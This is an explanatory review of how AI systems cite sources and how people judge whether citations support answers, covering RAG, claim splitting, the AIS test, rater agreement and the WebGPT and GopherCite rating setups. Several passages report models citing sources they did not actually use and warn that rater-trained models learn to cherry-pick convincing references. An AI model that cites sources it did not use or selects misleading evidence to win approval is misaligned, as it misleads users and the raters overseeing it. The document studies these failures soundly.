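# Do cited sources support AI answers, and can people check?

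## What it means for an answer to be supported by its sources

Many AI systems, including search engines, chatbots and tools that write long research reports, now answer questions by searching for documents, writing an answer from what they find, and citing the documents. Researchers call linking a generated statement to an identified source *attribution*. A source *supports* a claim if the source, read on its own, backs it. Citations let people check an answer without trusting the system that wrote it, provided that someone opens the source and correctly judges whether it supports the claim. How hard that is depends on what the checker has to decide.

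### From a question to a cited answer

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents for the question and a language model writes the answer with those documents in its input. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a simple version. They cut Wikipedia articles and web pages into passages of about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), ranked the passages by how well their words matched the question, and gave the model the top five as a numbered list. They prompted the model to answer only from those passages, to end every sentence with exactly one passage number, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer.

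Commercial systems automate more of this. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models first determine whether a search would improve the answer, then write the search queries, process the results and return text with inline citations. Anthropic splits documents into sentences before its Claude models cite them, so a citation can point to one sentence or several in a row.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a review of 134 papers, points out that standard RAG needs an added mechanism to produce citations. Of the 126 approaches it found that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve them before writing the answer, 18% write the answer first and then look for sources that match it, 4% search while writing, and 20% use documents supplied by the user. Most of the work reviewed cites whole documents (43%) or paragraphs (40%), and only 12% cites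 single sentences. When the citation is a whole document, readers have to find the relevant passage before judging whether it supports the answer.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A sentence is often too large a unit to mark as simply supported or unsupported. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences from the ChatGPT of that time held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. These sentences could be labelled "partial support", but Min and colleagues warned that people may disagree about what counts as partial. They split each text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reported the share that the source supports.

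Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use a language model to split text in three steps. The model selects the sentences that contain something verifiable, resolves ambiguous wording or sets the sentence aside if the context cannot resolve it, and breaks what remains into claims. They judge the result by whether the original text implies each claim, whether the claims cover everything verifiable in the text, and whether each claim can stand alone. The last criterion is the hardest to meet. For example, if a sentence says that John Smith supported government regulations in a podcast on electric vehicles, the extracted claim might be only "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and reject this broader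 claim, which the original sentence never made.

There is also no natural place to stop splitting a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into two claims, but one could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, illustrate the resulting trade-off with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Shortening it to "France has a population of 64.5 million" makes the claim fail against any source that counts the overseas departments, but scoring the full sentence as one claim gives it zero if only the year is wrong. They propose scoring the core claim and each qualifier separately, so that a wrong year would leave two of three units supported.

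The same answer, checked against the same sources, can get different scores depending on how its text is split into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports this for FActScore, which measures the share of an answer's facts that are supported. The choice of split could also affect citation recall (the share of statements that their citations fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their statement), since someone has to decide what counts as one statement.

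### Five questions about one citation

Take an invented page on the website of a local history society:

> The Harrow Mill footbridge opened in May 1931. The engineer Ada Quill designed it. The town closed the bridge after the flood of 1968 and reopened it in 1970.

Suppose also that the town's council minutes prove that the bridge opened in 1932, that the flood only damaged its handrails, and that Quill designed the town's railway station too. An AI system answers a question about the bridge with five cited statements.

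| Statement | Cited source | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Quill designed the bridge. | History page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1931. | History page | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quill also designed the railway station. | History page | Yes | No | Yes |
| The flood of 1968 destroyed the bridge, which reopened in 1970. | History page | Yes | In part | In part |
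| The bridge cost £4,000. | *Bridges of the Tessen Valley*, a book nobody wrote | No | No | Unknown |

**Does the source exist?** A citation to a book that doesn't exist is a *fabricated citation*, and a library catalogue is enough to expose it. Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search, commonly produced such references. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts them among the errors that are relatively easy to spot. A working link shows only that the source exists.

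**Does it support the claim?** The claim about the railway station has an *unsupporting citation*. The page is real and the claim is true, but the page doesn't mention a station. A reader who knows the town might well accept the claim without noticing. Comparing the words in a claim and its source does not help much in judging support, because a passage that contradicts a claim tends to use the same words. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared scientific claims with passages that supported or refuted them and found nearly the same word overlap (0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones, on a scale from 0 to 1).

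**Is the claim true?** The opening date is false, but the page supports it, so a rater who is asked about support should mark the citation as supporting. Min and colleagues designed their measure this way, judging each fact against a chosen source, Wikipedia, without trying to establish whether it was true in general. When Goo and colleagues ran a support checker on 843 medical questions with known correct answers, its verdicts matched those answers hardly better than chance. They had expected this because the checker tests only for support.

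**Is the source trustworthy?** Council minutes are better evidence for the opening date than the society's page, but nobody could learn that from the page alone. Even well-regarded sources can contain errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by the search-based system Perplexity AI, and one came from Wikipedia itself. The article's text credited a film-maker with several awards for one film, but a table on Wikipedia listed only one award, and the news story cited in the article did not support the larger number.

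**Did the model use the source?** The statement that Quill designed the bridge passes every test so far. The model may have taken the name from the page, or it may have produced it from its training data and then cited the page because it fits. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document was also retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. In their example about the capital of Germany, one retrieved document names Berlin as the capital and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model that has the answer stored from training may cite the first document, and its output is then identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. It may also cite the night-life document because the word "Berlin" occurs in it, in which case the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect.

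Since the output can look the same either way, researchers have to change the documents and see whether the citations change. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG, added them to other documents and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, and in 57% when it was a relevant one that the first answer had not cited. This test had no control condition. Khan and Bhuyan repeated it with one, on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a passage about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger passage was still available. The citation followed the planted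 words for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions built on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set built on web pages. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise an objection to reading the numbers this way: once the words are in the passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They had not hand-checked cases to see how often this applies. Both tests also used models from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current systems. Still, evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and checked whether the model still started a citation. The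 decision depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues measure influence more directly in *ContextCite*. They delete random sets of sentences from the documents, record how each deletion changes the probability of the statement the language model wrote, and fit a simple linear model that scores each sentence's influence. A sentence that plainly supports the claim can still score low if the language model would have produced the claim without it. The procedure takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer.

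Someone who has only the answer and the source can judge whether the source supports the answer, but not whether the AI used the source to write it. Studies that rely on raters therefore measure support, and they need a way to check the raters' accuracy.

### Agreement between raters

Most studies have no answer key, so they have two or more people judge the same citations and compare the verdicts. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which both gave the same verdict. It flatters raters when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

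kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two raters judge 100 citations, each marks 90 as supporting, and they agree on 84. The counts must then be these:

| | Rater B: supports | Rater B: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: supports** | 82 | 8 |
| **Rater A: does not** | 8 | 2 |

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 citations, each marks 90 as supporting the answer, and they agree on 84. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, both would have said "supports" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the citations and "does not" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each had marked 50 citations as supporting and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

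Kappa is low partly because the raters disagreed about which citations to reject. Each rejected ten, but only two of those were the same. Kappa also tends to be lower when one label is much more common than the other, so some researchers report agreement separately for each verdict. For "does not support", agreement is twice the number of citations that both raters rejected, divided by the two raters' total number of rejections, which gives 4/20, or 0.20. For "supports", the same calculation gives 164/180, or 0.91.

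Goo and colleagues found the same pattern in practice when they ran three automated checkers on 300 citations from AI systems that summarise scientific literature. Any two checkers agreed on 83% to 92% of the citations, but kappa was 0.22 to 0.26. Agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on supported citations and 0.27 to 0.30 on rejected ones. The estimates are also imprecise because the checkers rejected so few citations. For one pair of checkers, the 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.05 to 0.48.

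### Agreement and accuracy

Two raters can agree and both be wrong. If both read "closed the bridge after the flood" as meaning that the flood destroyed the bridge, both will approve the source as support for that claim. They can also make the same mistake because they saw only a misleading extract or followed the same bad instruction. Two raters who approve every citation in a set of 100 agree perfectly but miss any bad ones.

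Disagreement between raters puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. Assuming a right answer exists, one of the two raters must be wrong on each of the 16 disputed citations in the example. That makes at least 16 errors in 200 judgments, so their average accuracy is at most 92%. It could be far lower, because the table doesn't show whether the 84 shared verdicts were right.

To find that out, a study needs cases with known answers. Researchers can construct these cases, for example by changing a date in a passage, or have careful human judges label them. Such human judgments are called *gold labels*. Goo and colleagues tested their checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages with gold labels. A small model trained for the task accepted 90% of the supporting passages but rejected only 54% of the others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accepted only 46% of the supporting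 passages but rejected 92% of the others. Agreement figures could not have shown that GPT-4o was rejecting more than half of the supporting passages. Goo and colleagues argue that a majority vote among the checkers would not have shown this either, because a vote also isn't checked against known answers.

The share of good citations a checker approves and the share of bad ones it catches have to be reported separately. If 90 of 100 citations are good, a checker that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no bad citations. The known cases used to test a checker also have to be as hard as the real ones. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of bad citations when the bad ones were unrelated passages from the same paper. On 71 harder cases, where the passage was on topic but did not support the claim, the same threshold caught 37%.

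## The "according to the source" test and its first annotation study

Two raters who disagree about a citation may be answering different questions. Until 2021 this was hard to rule out, because research groups wrote their own instructions for judging support and often didn't publish them. In a preprint that year, a team at Google proposed a common test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), and tried it with trained raters. Put simply, a source supports a statement if one can correctly say "According to the source" and then add the statement. The final version of the paper, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues), appeared in 2023.

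### The definition

The definition starts with the *standalone proposition*, which Rashkin and colleagues define as a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was spoken. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies. "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell when he was that age.

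The test compares a standalone proposition s with P, the parts of a text collection such as Wikipedia that the AI system cites. The proposition is attributable to P if and only if a generic hearer will affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", interpreting s as of a specified time. The system has to supply P along with s, so an uncited statement fails even if a supporting page is easy to find. P may be a single paragraph or several passages, and the hearer may combine passages or do arithmetic with them.

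### What a sentence means in its conversation

Many sentences in a chat can't be understood on their own. In the main example of Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". To test this reply, one first has to write out its *explicature*, a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions and makes sense without the conversation: "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A reply of just "25 years old" has the same explicature.

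Write c for the context, meaning the earlier conversation and the time, and E(c, s) for the explicature of sentence s in that context. The sentence passes the full test if it meets four conditions:

1. The system cites parts P of some corpus K.
2. The meaning of s in c is clear, so E(c, s) exists.
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer will affirm "According to P, E(c, s)", with the chosen level of confidence.

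If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", the answer would have failed condition 2, because nobody had mentioned a band. "Have you heard that album?" fails condition 3, because its explicature is a question. Rashkin and colleagues left the handling of questions like this to future work.

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) had used nearly the same idea in *Decontextualization*, a study of rewriting sentences so that they stand alone. They deliberately did not require the rewrite to preserve what a speaker only implies. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and the answer is that its best result was reaching the 2018 final. The rewritten sentence has to keep the claim about the best result, but it can lose the implied "no". An AI answer could mislead by stating something its source supports while implying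 something the source does not, and still meet the formal definition of AIS. In practice, Rashkin and colleagues were stricter than their definition. They counted misleading wording and missing context as failures, and told raters to consider whether the source's author would accept the statement as an accurate representation.

People also disagree about what a sentence needs to stand alone. When Choi and colleagues asked experts and crowdworkers whether a sentence could be rewritten to stand alone, the experts reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two judges) of 0.51 and the crowdworkers 0.30. *Exploding Explicatures*, a paper in the philosophy of language, argues that theorists define explicatures in three ways that can pick out different things. Raters did not have to resolve these disagreements because they worked from examples of replies with paraphrases. But the restored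 words can determine the verdict. When *LAQuer* (2025) applied AIS to single facts rewritten to stand alone, the restored context was often the part without a source. In one example, a method found the passages behind several "issues" but none for "Supreme Court".

### How much a rater has to supply

The Wikipedia paragraph in the Harrison example gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and dates "his debut solo album" to November 1968. To affirm the statement about his age, a rater has to subtract the years, notice that his birthday had passed by November, and take "his" to mean Harrison's. Rashkin and colleagues count the statement as attributable, and note that even interpreting the pronoun takes some cultural knowledge, such as that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums.

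Their second example requires more of the rater. The source gives running times of 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of "The Fellowship of the Ring", 179 for "The Two Towers" and 201 for "The Return of the King", and the statement says that the full "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions. Someone familiar with the longer extended editions might well object to the word "full". Rashkin and colleagues give no verdict on this example and use it to show that the necessary knowledge varies from person to person.

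In the preprint, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) wrote that they told raters to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. Taken literally, this instruction would rule out the running-time statement and perhaps even the one about Harrison. They left the sentence about this instruction out of the journal version, where they acknowledge that raters may differ in how strictly they apply the test.

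### Two questions, one at a time

Each rater first saw the AI-written text and, for chat replies, the earlier conversation, but not the source. The rater then answered whether all the information in the text was "interpretable to you". Only raters who said yes then saw the source and answered whether it fully supported all of that information. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because people in conversation cooperate to make sense of each other, so raters may forgive an unclear sentence, especially if the source makes it clear. They found this step crucial for getting strict answers.

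The answer to the second question is yes only if the source supports every part of the statement. In one example from the instructions, the statement that New York's subway opened in "late 1904" fails because the source page gives only the year. Rashkin and colleagues chose yes/no answers to keep the task simple. They had raters judge whole summaries because sentences that are each correct can mislead together, for example if events are in the wrong order. Raters could flag items with garbled text, a source too short to judge, or a topic that required expertise, and flagged ratings did not count.

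The annotators were nine paid, full-time raters in Hyderabad, India, who were native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items for each task, they justified every rating in writing, and the researchers used these justifications to find common errors and revise the instructions. The raters then collected hard cases for the researchers to rule on, and recurring patterns were added to the guidelines. With practice, the average time to rate a chat reply fell from 137 seconds at the start of the main study to 73 at the end, and the average for a news summary fell from 308 seconds to 264.

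### The scores

Rashkin and colleagues used four datasets in which every text comes with a source. QReCC contains question-and-answer conversations with a retrieved passage, and Wizard of Wikipedia contains chats based on sentences from Wikipedia. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with summaries, and ToTTo pairs tables with one-sentence descriptions. Raters judged 200 texts per AI model and some of each dataset's human-written reference texts. Five raters judged each text, and the majority decided. The AIS score is the share of interpretable texts judged fully supported.

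| Dataset | AI texts: interpretable | AI texts: AIS score | Human-written texts: AIS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | 43–99% | 22–88% | 88% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 84–100% | 20–92% | 16% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 90% | 87–99% | 54% |
| ToTTo | 79–91% | 85–89% | 91% |

Each range runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The differences in score mostly matched the researchers' predictions, which is good evidence that the test measures what it should. On QReCC, versions of Google's T5 model trained for the task scored 87% to 88% with the source passage and 22% to 25% without it. A summariser that copied sentences from the article scored 99%, while one that used its own wording scored 87%. The models all predate ChatGPT, so the scores don't apply to current systems.

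An AIS score can overstate a model's performance because it leaves out the texts that raters could not interpret. The small T5 model without task training scored 83% on QReCC, but raters could interpret only 43% of its replies, so about 36% of all its replies passed both questions.

The human-written texts did surprisingly badly on two datasets. The crowdworkers who wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues were free to add their own thoughts and experiences, and one reply begins "my parents are from kentucky!" Some CNN/DailyMail summaries relied on a headline, a picture or something readers would already know, such as Blackpool being bottom of their league. An AI model that learns to imitate such texts also learns to add things that aren't in its source.

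### Where raters agreed and where they did not

Rashkin and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle more than two raters. A negative value means agreement worse than chance. Two of the researchers also judged 50 texts from each of two datasets, first separately and then together, to produce an expert verdict.

| Comparison | Interpretable: pairs agreeing | Interpretable: alpha | Supported: pairs agreeing | Supported: alpha |
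|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC, among raters | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, among raters | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| CNN/DailyMail, among raters | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| ToTTo, among raters | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |
| QReCC, raters and experts | 81% | 0.54 | 78% | 0.54 |
| CNN/DailyMail, raters and experts | 60% | −0.04 | 86% | 0.61 |

The raters agreed fairly well about support on every dataset. Alpha for interpretability was low on Wizard of Wikipedia, at least partly because raters found nearly all of those texts interpretable, and alpha can be low when one verdict is very common.

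Agreement was weakest on whether news summaries were interpretable. Alpha was 0.46 among the raters and slightly below chance between the raters and the experts. The summaries imitate the short highlights that news sites print above an article, which can be vague. In one, a lecturer promises that anyone can improve "their tasting skills" in four hours, but the summary doesn't say what they would be tasting. The raters found this interpretable and the experts did not. Yet a lead on the annotation team had checked a sample of the team's work on summaries and rated its quality at 98%. Apparently, a team can apply its own reading of the instructions consistently and still differ from the people who wrote them.

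Rashkin and colleagues found that most disagreements between raters and experts came from vague texts or sources, where the raters tended to be lenient and the experts critical. In one QReCC case, the reply said that John Mayer created a charitable fund, while the passage attributed the fund to "mayer". The raters accepted this, but the experts rejected it because the surname alone might refer to someone else. However, the passage later mentions "john mayer items" that the fund auctions, so the raters' reading is easy to defend. The raters could also be strict about names. Three of the five rejected a reply that named Ann Veneman when the passage had only "she" and "veneman".

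Other researchers soon adopted the test. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) treated human AIS ratings as the gold standard, and *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) asked three raters the two questions about each answer. A 2023 audit of four AI search engines and the TREC 2024 evaluation used versions of the test, while DeepMind's GopherCite project used a different definition of support. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on misattributed numbers in papers written by AI agents, still cites Rashkin and colleagues as showing that people can judge attribution reliably. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, trained raters agreed reliably with one another, but experts disagreed with their support judgments on QReCC about one time in five.

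### What the definition leaves open

Rashkin and colleagues call the generic hearer a theoretical idealisation that they adopted for convenience, and in practice they replace it with a sample of raters. Research on textual entailment, which studies whether one text implies another, already had a similar figure. The *7th Textual Entailment Challenge* (2011), run by the US standards agency NIST, defines one text as entailing another if a human reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true.

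*Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, shows that definitions of this kind are too broad. A person who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer that they are reading something, and a person who reads "All your base are belong to us" can infer that the writer is not a native speaker. Neither text implies what the reader infers. The phrase "according to" excludes both inferences from AIS, since nobody would say that, according to a sentence about lions, they are reading.

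Korman and colleagues also replace what a reader *would infer* with what a reader *would be justified in inferring*. This difference points to a weakness in AIS, which only requires that its hearer would affirm the statement. If most raters misread the page about the Harrow Mill footbridge as saying that the flood destroyed it, the AIS definition gives no clear reason to call them wrong, unless we assume the generic hearer reads more carefully than they do.

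Better raters would not remove all disagreement either. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) traces it to the meaning of the sentences, gaps in the guidelines, and the behaviour of the annotators. Only the last depends on who does the rating. Rashkin and colleagues accept that some disagreement will remain, noting that journalists, researchers and judges often disagree legitimately.

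The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" lets whoever runs the study decide how strict to be. Rashkin and colleagues intended this, writing that users of AIS "still need to decide where to draw the line". Later studies have set very different standards. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) requires that the source "unambiguously contains or explicitly entails" the information. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) calls for generous judgments and counts partial support. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) counts evidence as support if it gives any more reason to believe the claim. A page that dates the subway to 1904 would not support "late 1904" under the first rule, probably would under the second, and would under the third.

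Rashkin and colleagues ran a small test of the effect of strictness. They gave 200 news summaries, including the 50 with expert verdicts, to new, untrained raters. When raters answered the original yes/no questions, their majority verdict matched the experts' on only 27 of the 50. Other new raters, using a five-point scale, matched the experts on 31 when only the top score counted as support and on 27 when the top two did, a difference small enough to be chance. The trained raters' individual support judgments had matched the experts' 86% of the time, which suggests that training matters a lot, although the two sets of figures may not treat interpretability in the same way. The AI models ranked in the same order in every version of the task, so changing the threshold may change their scores without changing how they compare.

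AIS also doesn't measure whether the source is correct. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to ignore the source's trustworthiness, which they considered important but meant to evaluate in a separate task. They wanted to avoid absolute judgments of fact, and they describe checking against a known source as necessary but not sufficient for good text. AIS doesn't measure whether a reply is relevant, either. When asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, one model listed the bands at its forefront. The reply passed because the passage supported the list, even though it didn't answer the question.

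A single verdict on a whole text also gives readers little help in finding the problem. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) criticises AIS for working with whole documents, which it calls "not useful for humans", and checks each sentence of the source instead. Rashkin and colleagues tried splitting the AI-written summary into sentences. This raised the raters' average time per summary from 204 to 258 seconds, and they found the task harder. In every version, the raters said reading the source took longest, especially when the support was missing, because they then had to read the whole article to be sure. Rashkin and colleagues suggested that future studies highlight important terms in the source to speed this up.

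## WebGPT and GopherCite: raters who saw only extracts chosen by the model

Rashkin and colleagues' raters spent most of their time reading the source. OpenAI, with WebGPT in 2021, and DeepMind, with GopherCite in 2022, tried to cut this work by having the model choose the passages that raters would see. Both were research systems that answered questions from web pages and were trained on human ratings. Rating mistakes mattered more than in an ordinary evaluation because training pushed the model towards whatever the raters approved.

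Many of the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. To check such an answer from scratch, a rater would have to research the topic, and two raters might reach different conclusions. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argued in *WebGPT* that it is much easier to judge how well a set of sources supports a claim than whether the claim is true. They expected references to make ratings more accurate and to raise agreement between raters, since researchers can write a clear procedure for judging support. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had the same aim in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, and argued that raters can check a specific quote faster than a link to a whole page.

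### How WebGPT collected its extracts

WebGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and the visible part of the current page. It replied with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The software stored each quoted passage with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model issued a stop command or reached a limit on its actions or the total length of its quotes. The model then received only the question and the stored extracts, and wrote its answer from them.

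One randomly chosen question was why people decided that certain words are "bad". WebGPT collected five extracts from three websites, and its answer cites two of them, both from the same Vermont Public Radio page. A rater could confirm from these two that the page links "bad" words to topics such as bathroom functions. The extracts from the other two sites make similar points about taboo subjects. But a rater could not tell from the extracts whether the model had left out a page that contradicted the answer.

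OpenAI first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations of browsing. It then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person chose between two answers to the same question. It used most of these to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted score. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

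### Seven steps for the rater, one rating for training

Nakano and colleagues gave raters this procedure for comparing two answers:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy each reference is, if the answer relies on it.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it is supported and how relevant it is.
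5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what they say, and coherence.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall.

WebGPT's raters counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They did not have to do their own research. This standard is looser about common knowledge than the "according to the source" test, but stricter about sources. A rater could reject a claim either because the extract did not back it or because it came from an unreliable website. Nakano and colleagues called their rules for grading trust "difficult judgment calls" and did not expect everyone to agree with them.

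Of these ratings, training used only the overall choice in step 7, and it merged "much better" with "better". The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final choice in 90% of comparisons. The instructions told them to treat unsupported information as the most important factor in that choice. But if a rater preferred an answer with one unsupported claim because it was more useful overall, the reward model learned only that this answer was better.

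Two raters agreed 73% of the time, and a rater and a researcher agreed 74% of the time, with half credit given when only one of them called the answers equally good. People choosing at random would score a little over 50% on this measure. The figures appear to describe which answer people preferred overall, so they don't show how well raters agreed about support. Nakano and colleagues expected references to raise agreement, but they didn't test this by having raters judge the same answers with and without references. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, although most raters had a university degree. Five people supplied about half the data, so the reward model learned largely from their preferences.

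### Errors that raters miss and errors they cannot see

Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT invented fewer plausible falsehoods than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. The falsehoods that remained were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information. Raters should be able to catch many of these by carefully comparing the answer with its extracts. If they missed them even with the extracts, then finding the right passage for a rater solves only part of the problem of checking answers.

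Cherry-picked evidence is a harder problem, because a rater can read every extract correctly and still be misled. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

The WebGPT researchers saw early signs of cherry-picking in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. They took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each. One believing question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Believing questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive because the sample was small. They found no clear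 sign that the wording changed how often WebGPT rejected or endorsed the false belief. Even if believing questions do get more inaccurate answers, that is weak evidence of cherry-picking, because a search based on a believing question may return worse pages.

### GopherCite and the single quote

GopherCite was built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The system sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search and gave the model long sections of the resulting pages. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page, separated by special markers. The software kept the quote verbatim by blocking any token that would not continue a run of text in the supplied pages.

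This prevents the model from making up a quote, but a genuine quote can still leave out something important. DeepMind's handwritten examples of the format included quotes that skipped text. One read "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation", where the ellipsis replaced the end of one sentence and all of the next. The omission was harmless, but a rater who saw only the quote couldn't tell.

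Raters saw two answers to each question. Each answer came with its quote and the title of the page, but not the web address, and raters were not supposed to look anything up. Menick and colleagues asked two questions about each answer:

- **"Is the answer a plausible reply to the question?"** It had to be "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". An answer failed if it was off-topic or incoherent, or if it was unclear whether it made sense as a reply.
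- **"Is the answer supported by the accompanying evidence?"** The evidence had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". An answer failed if the rater needed any more information, or happened to know that it was false.

The words "whole answer" make the second question as strict as the "according to the source" test, but "convince you" makes the verdict depend on how easily the rater is convinced. The word "true" also requires more than a quote can show. The instructions partly avoided this problem by telling raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

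Two answers that Menick and colleagues picked at random show how raters applied the second question. One question asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire that is home to a rugby league team. GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence saying that Castleford has such a team. The answer is correct, but the raters marked it as unsupported, since the quote mentions neither the county nor the river. Another question asked why Swiss watches are so sought after. GopherCite answered that they cover the entire price range, and supplied a quote saying that they do. The raters marked this as supported, although they could have seen from the quote alone that it doesn't give this as the reason people want the watches.

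After answering the two questions, raters chose the answer they preferred. Their instructions were to favour answers that required less reading, for example because the evidence was shorter. That makes sense for a busy user, but it also rewards a model for leaving out context that the raters could not see.

### Choosing the raters and training the reward model

To select raters, Menick and colleagues first had 100 people judge 20 comparisons that the researchers had also judged. Candidates had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on support, on plausibility and on overall preference, and 24 of them passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113. With only 20 comparisons, someone who would match the researchers' preferences 75% of the time in the long run has about a 23% chance of matching at least 17 (85%). Selecting for agreement would have excluded careless raters, but also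 anyone who read the quotes more critically than the researchers did, and it can't show whether the researchers were right.

Support ratings played a larger part in GopherCite's training than in WebGPT's. DeepMind first trained Gopher on answers that raters had marked as both supported and plausible. It then trained a reward model on about 33,000 pairs of answers to predict which answer raters would prefer and whether each was both supported and plausible.

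The reward model received the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the page, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to score answers using the same information as a human user. If the next sentence on the page contradicted the quote, neither the raters nor the reward model could penalise the answer for it. The best versions of GopherCite generated 16 or 64 answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest, which favours quotes that look convincing on their own.

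About 5,800 of the training pairs came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and in some of these the bad answer quoted random sentences. These can teach a reward model to reject irrelevant quotes. Quotes that are on topic but don't support the claim are harder to catch, as Goo and colleagues found with their checkers.

### The rejected gold answers

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset in which human annotators had marked a short answer (the gold answer) and a supporting passage (the gold evidence) in a Wikipedia article. To see how much the evidence mattered, the researchers also paired the gold answers with worse evidence from the same articles.

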